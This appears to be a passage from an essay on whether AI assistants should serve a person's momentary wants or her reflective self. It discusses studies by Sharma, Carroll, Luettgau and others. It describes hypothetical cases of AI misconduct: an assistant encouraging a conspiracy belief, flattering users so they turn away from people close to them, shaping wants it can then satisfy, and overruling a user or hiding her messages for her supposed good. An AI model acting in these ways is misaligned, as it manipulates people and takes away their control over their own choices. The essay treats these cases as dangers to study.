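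Sharma and colleagues also allow that the high ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. A whole-person theorist could say that the student wants someone else to write a difficult message to her father, and that this wish is as much her own as any principle about honesty. If she is still happy with the message a month later, it's hard to see what the theorist has missed.

The exception is more worrying. Someone who believes, with an assistant's encouragement, that her family is conspiring against her may endorse everything the assistant led her to do. Her approval is sincere, conscious and lasting, but the assistant helped produce it. Later endorsement is therefore weak evidence that an assistant served someone well, unless the person also understands what happened.

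Other studies show that people do act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people told Luettgau and colleagues they had followed its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. But in another experiment, people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons. People can also follow advice without being glad they did.

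Flattery also seems to affect whom people want to ask. In a three-week experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI or had no AI to talk to. People usually preferred to ask those close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. Much of the effect came from feeling understood, and it didn't come from feeling more certain. If the student's assistant made her feel understood every night, she might keep choosing it for a reason that had little to do with how good its advice was.

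Researchers could test endorsement better by randomly assigning people to different assistants and asking them weeks later about particular decisions, whether or not anyone had complained. They should ask each person more than once, in different moods, and check what she believes the assistant did.

### Exploiting her and overruling her

The typical danger of the whole-person view is that an assistant will exploit people's impulses and call it service. If what the student does at ten is as much her own as what she planned at noon, a company that earns money from her browsing can say it is giving her what she wants, even if it spent months creating the habit.

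Defenders of the whole person can reply that this company is serving one of her states and ignoring the rest. She is also the person who feels awful at her seminar, envies her friends' marks and eventually deletes her account. A view that counts every state has to count how she is at noon as well as at ten. This is a fair reply to a website that measures only her clicks, but an assistant that counts all her states can still gain by moving her into the ones that are easiest to satisfy, as with Bob. The view therefore needs another rule, that an assistant gets no credit for satisfying wants it has created. Carroll and colleagues consider a strict version, which forbids the system to make a person's wants develop differently from how they would have without it. That would protect Bob, but it might also stop the student's assistant from helping her to sleep better, since she wants different things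 when she's rested.

On the conscious-self view, the danger is that an assistant will overrule people in the name of their better selves. The holiday planner did this, and it could have defended every step by saying the woman would agree if she thought for long enough. She can't easily contradict a prediction about what she would conclude after years more thought. An assistant that was sure the student really wanted to be a lawyer might hide her friends' messages until she had finished the chapter.

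The best reply is that authority belongs to the woman's actual reflection, not to an AI's forecast of it. The holiday planner should have told her what it suspected and let her decide. Sharma and colleagues recommend something similar, because they think people have to discover their values for themselves and that an assistant can help without supplying the answers.

This rules out the worst cases, but it doesn't help much when a person's actual reflections disagree. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman, Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order her some fast food. If the second request is only a craving, a defender of the conscious self will want the assistant to refuse. But Alice may have thought about it and decided that she was being too strict, like Joe in the cafeteria. Her assistant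 could ask her, but people's answers depend partly on when and how somebody asks, so a clever assistant could steer her towards either answer.

Carroll and colleagues' most cautious objective favours neither side. It allows the system to act only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would consider the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. For the student, that would probably rule out both locking her browser and finding her more threads. It might allow the assistant to suggest at six o'clock that she meet a friend at the café and bring her notes, if she'd be glad of that at noon and at ten.

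Often no intervention passes this test. With Bob, the only permitted policy is to leave him alone, which seems right. But leaving the student alone at ten o'clock means leaving her with Reddit, where other people's software already selects what she sees next.
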